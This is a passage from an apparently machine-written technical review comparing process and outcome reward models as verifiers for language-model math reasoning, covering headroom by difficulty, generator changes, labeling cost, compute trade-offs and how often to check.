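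Three of the Qwen team's benchmarks show how headroom and gains change with difficulty. The verifiers chose from eight solutions by the 7B generator, and gains are measured in points over the vote.

| Benchmark | No right candidate | Headroom | Gain, 72B PRM | Gain, 72B ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.9% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| MATH | 8.0% | 4.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 40.4% | 15.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

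Both verifiers gained more on the harder sets, even though two-fifths of the OlympiadBench problems had no correct candidate. But the PRM's advantage over the ORM did not grow with difficulty, since the ORM was better on the hardest set. In *Math-Shepherd*, by contrast, the PRM's lead was larger on MATH than on the easier GSM8K.

The claim that step scores help most on moderately difficult problems rests mainly on studies of search, where a verifier prunes unfinished solutions. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) finds that guided search helped most on these problems. With more samples, search guided by either step or outcome scores fell behind plain repeated sampling, and by a wider margin on harder problems. The study measures whether search finds any correct solution, so it does not show whether step or outcome scores are better for choosing among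 finished solutions.

A verifier's approval is also less reliable on hard problems. Suppose a verifier accepts every right solution and 5% of wrong ones. About 5% of the solutions it accepts are wrong if half of all solutions are right, but 83% are wrong if only 1% of all solutions are right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this effect and tests it with human experts, who found more false approvals among problems that had needed more attempts. Language-model judges underestimated this effect.

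If wrong answers do harm, it can be best to stop sampling early. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied programs that pass their tests but contain hidden bugs. Easy tasks were solved within a few attempts, so the programs that passed later came mostly from hard tasks, where hidden bugs were more likely. When buggy programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was finite and often low, even if computation was free.

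### What happens when the generator changes?

A verifier that works well for one generator may add little for another. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 7B generator with its 72B version, the headroom fell only from 8.5 to 7.3 points, but the share of it that the 72B PRM captured fell from 36% to 7%. With the 72B generator, the 7B PRM scored 69.9%, slightly below the vote's 70.2%.

The whole deficit comes from MMLU STEM, the multiple-choice benchmark, where the PRM scored 76.4% and the vote 84.9%. On the other six benchmarks, the PRM beat the vote by an average of 1.0 point. The team sees the deficit as a sign that a 7B PRM struggles to supervise a 72B generator, but the format of the questions seems to have mattered more than the size of the generator. Unfamiliarity with solutions from larger models is also an unlikely cause, because the PRM was trained on solutions from both 7B and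 72B models.

When Hou and colleagues switched from a GLM generator to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their PRMs still generally outperformed the ORMs on mathematics. Larger pools of samples usually improved accuracy, but sometimes lowered it on GPQA and LiveCodeBench.

Iyengar found that, for 16 of 19 reward models, wrong MATH-500 answers from a 70B Llama model passed a fixed score threshold more often than those from an 8B model. The difference disappeared when each generator had its own threshold, set so that 90% of its right answers passed, because the stronger model's solutions had received higher scores overall. This matters for a verifier that accepts or rejects single solutions or compares solutions from different generators, but less for Best-of-N with one generator, where only the order of the scores counts.

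### What does it cost to get step labels?

Monte Carlo labeling of a ten-step solution uses 80 completions, and those that start from later steps are shorter. If all steps are equally long, the completions contain as much text as 36 full solutions, or 37 with the labeled solution itself. An ORM could therefore train on about 37 times as many solutions for the same amount of generated text, which is close to the 38.8-fold saving reported for the implicit PRM.

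In experiments with up to 40 solutions to each of 11,000 training questions, Hou and colleagues found that adding new questions improved a reward model more than adding solutions to the same questions. In an equal-cost test, the saving should therefore go towards new training questions for the ORM, where they are available, as well as more solutions to the existing ones.

Training uses compute once, while verification uses it on every problem. Discriminative ORMs and PRMs of the same size need about the same compute for verification, since both score a solution in one pass.

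### Should the compute go to verification or to more solutions?

Montgomery and colleagues measured how long each option took on AIME 2025 with one H100 graphics processor. Their generative verifier was Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes out its checks.

| Work on 32 solutions | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 s |
| Scoring them with the 1.5B ORM | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 s |
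| Writing one check of each | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| Writing two checks of each | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 s |

Scoring the solutions for a weighted vote added only 2% to the computation and 0.1% to the time. Generating a written check took more computation than generating a solution. A user could draw about 33 solutions with the computation needed for eight solutions with two checks each.

With equal computation, score-weighted voting and a similar hybrid beat Heimdall's best set-up when each problem was given no more than about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly the computation needed for 35 solutions. Above that level, written checks did better because further solutions added little. Montgomery and colleagues cite an analysis by Singhi and colleagues in which written checks needed up to eight times the computation of majority voting to match it. None of these comparisons included a PRM.

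Repeating a check may not help either. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen language-model judge with a majority vote of nine calls. On GPQA, the nine calls raised accuracy by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, they made almost no difference, because at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers, so extra calls mostly repeated the mistake. Iyengar recommends measuring such errors on a small labeled sample before dividing a budget between generating solutions and checking them.

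Reading or writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 72B PRM uses roughly ten times as much computation to read a solution as a 7B generator uses to write it. Generating eight solutions with the 7B model and scoring them with the PRM therefore takes slightly more computation than generating eight equally long solutions with the 72B model. In the Qwen team's tests, the 7B model with the PRM reached 69.3%, while plain voting over the 72B model's solutions reached 70.2%. The larger generator was therefore the better use of computation, although the 7B model with the PRM would be faster in practice because a model can read many tokens at once but writes them one by one.

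### How often should a verifier check?

A PRM can also score unfinished solutions, so designers can choose how often to use it. Chen and colleagues vary the number of steps g between checks. The method is beam search when g = 1, keeping only the best unfinished solutions after every step, and Best-of-N when g is the length of a whole solution.

They tuned g on separate problems and tested it on MATH-500. With a budget of 64 generations, the tuned search reached 90.1% using about half the computation of Best-of-N, which reached 87.6%. Both methods used the same PRM, so its scores were more useful for stopping bad solutions early than for ranking finished ones. Fewer checks worked better with strong generators and large budgets, while hard problems needed more.

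*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that larger budgets favor more frequent checks. It compares voting, an ORM and a PRM at what it describes as equal compute, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the generator.

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
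| Majority vote | 70.4 | 87.2 | 23.3 |
| Best-of-N with an ORM | 73.8 | 89.5 | 26.7 |
| Beam search with a PRM | 76.1 | 90.4 | 33.3 |
| Adaptive checking | 78.5 | 91.8 | 36.7 |

The comparison is weak evidence on whether step scores help Best-of-N, because the ORM ranked finished solutions while the PRM guided a search, and the two verifiers were different models. Adaptive checking leads on AIME by a single problem. The text also states that the PRM was better at every difficulty with a high budget, but the ORM was ahead on easy problems, by 89.7% to 87.4%.

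The theory behind the adaptive method has problems too. It assumes that finer checking is more accurate, which is part of what needs to be shown. Its formula for the chance of selecting a right answer is

$$F = 1 - (1-\delta)^N (1-P_{\text{sel}})$$

where δ is the chance that one solution is right and $P_{\text{sel}}$ is the chance that the verifier identifies a right one. With a single solution, δ = 0.5 and $P_{\text{sel}}$ = 0.8, the formula gives 90%, although the only candidate is right half the time. That is higher than pass@N allows, so the formula cannot establish when step-by-step checking is worth its cost.
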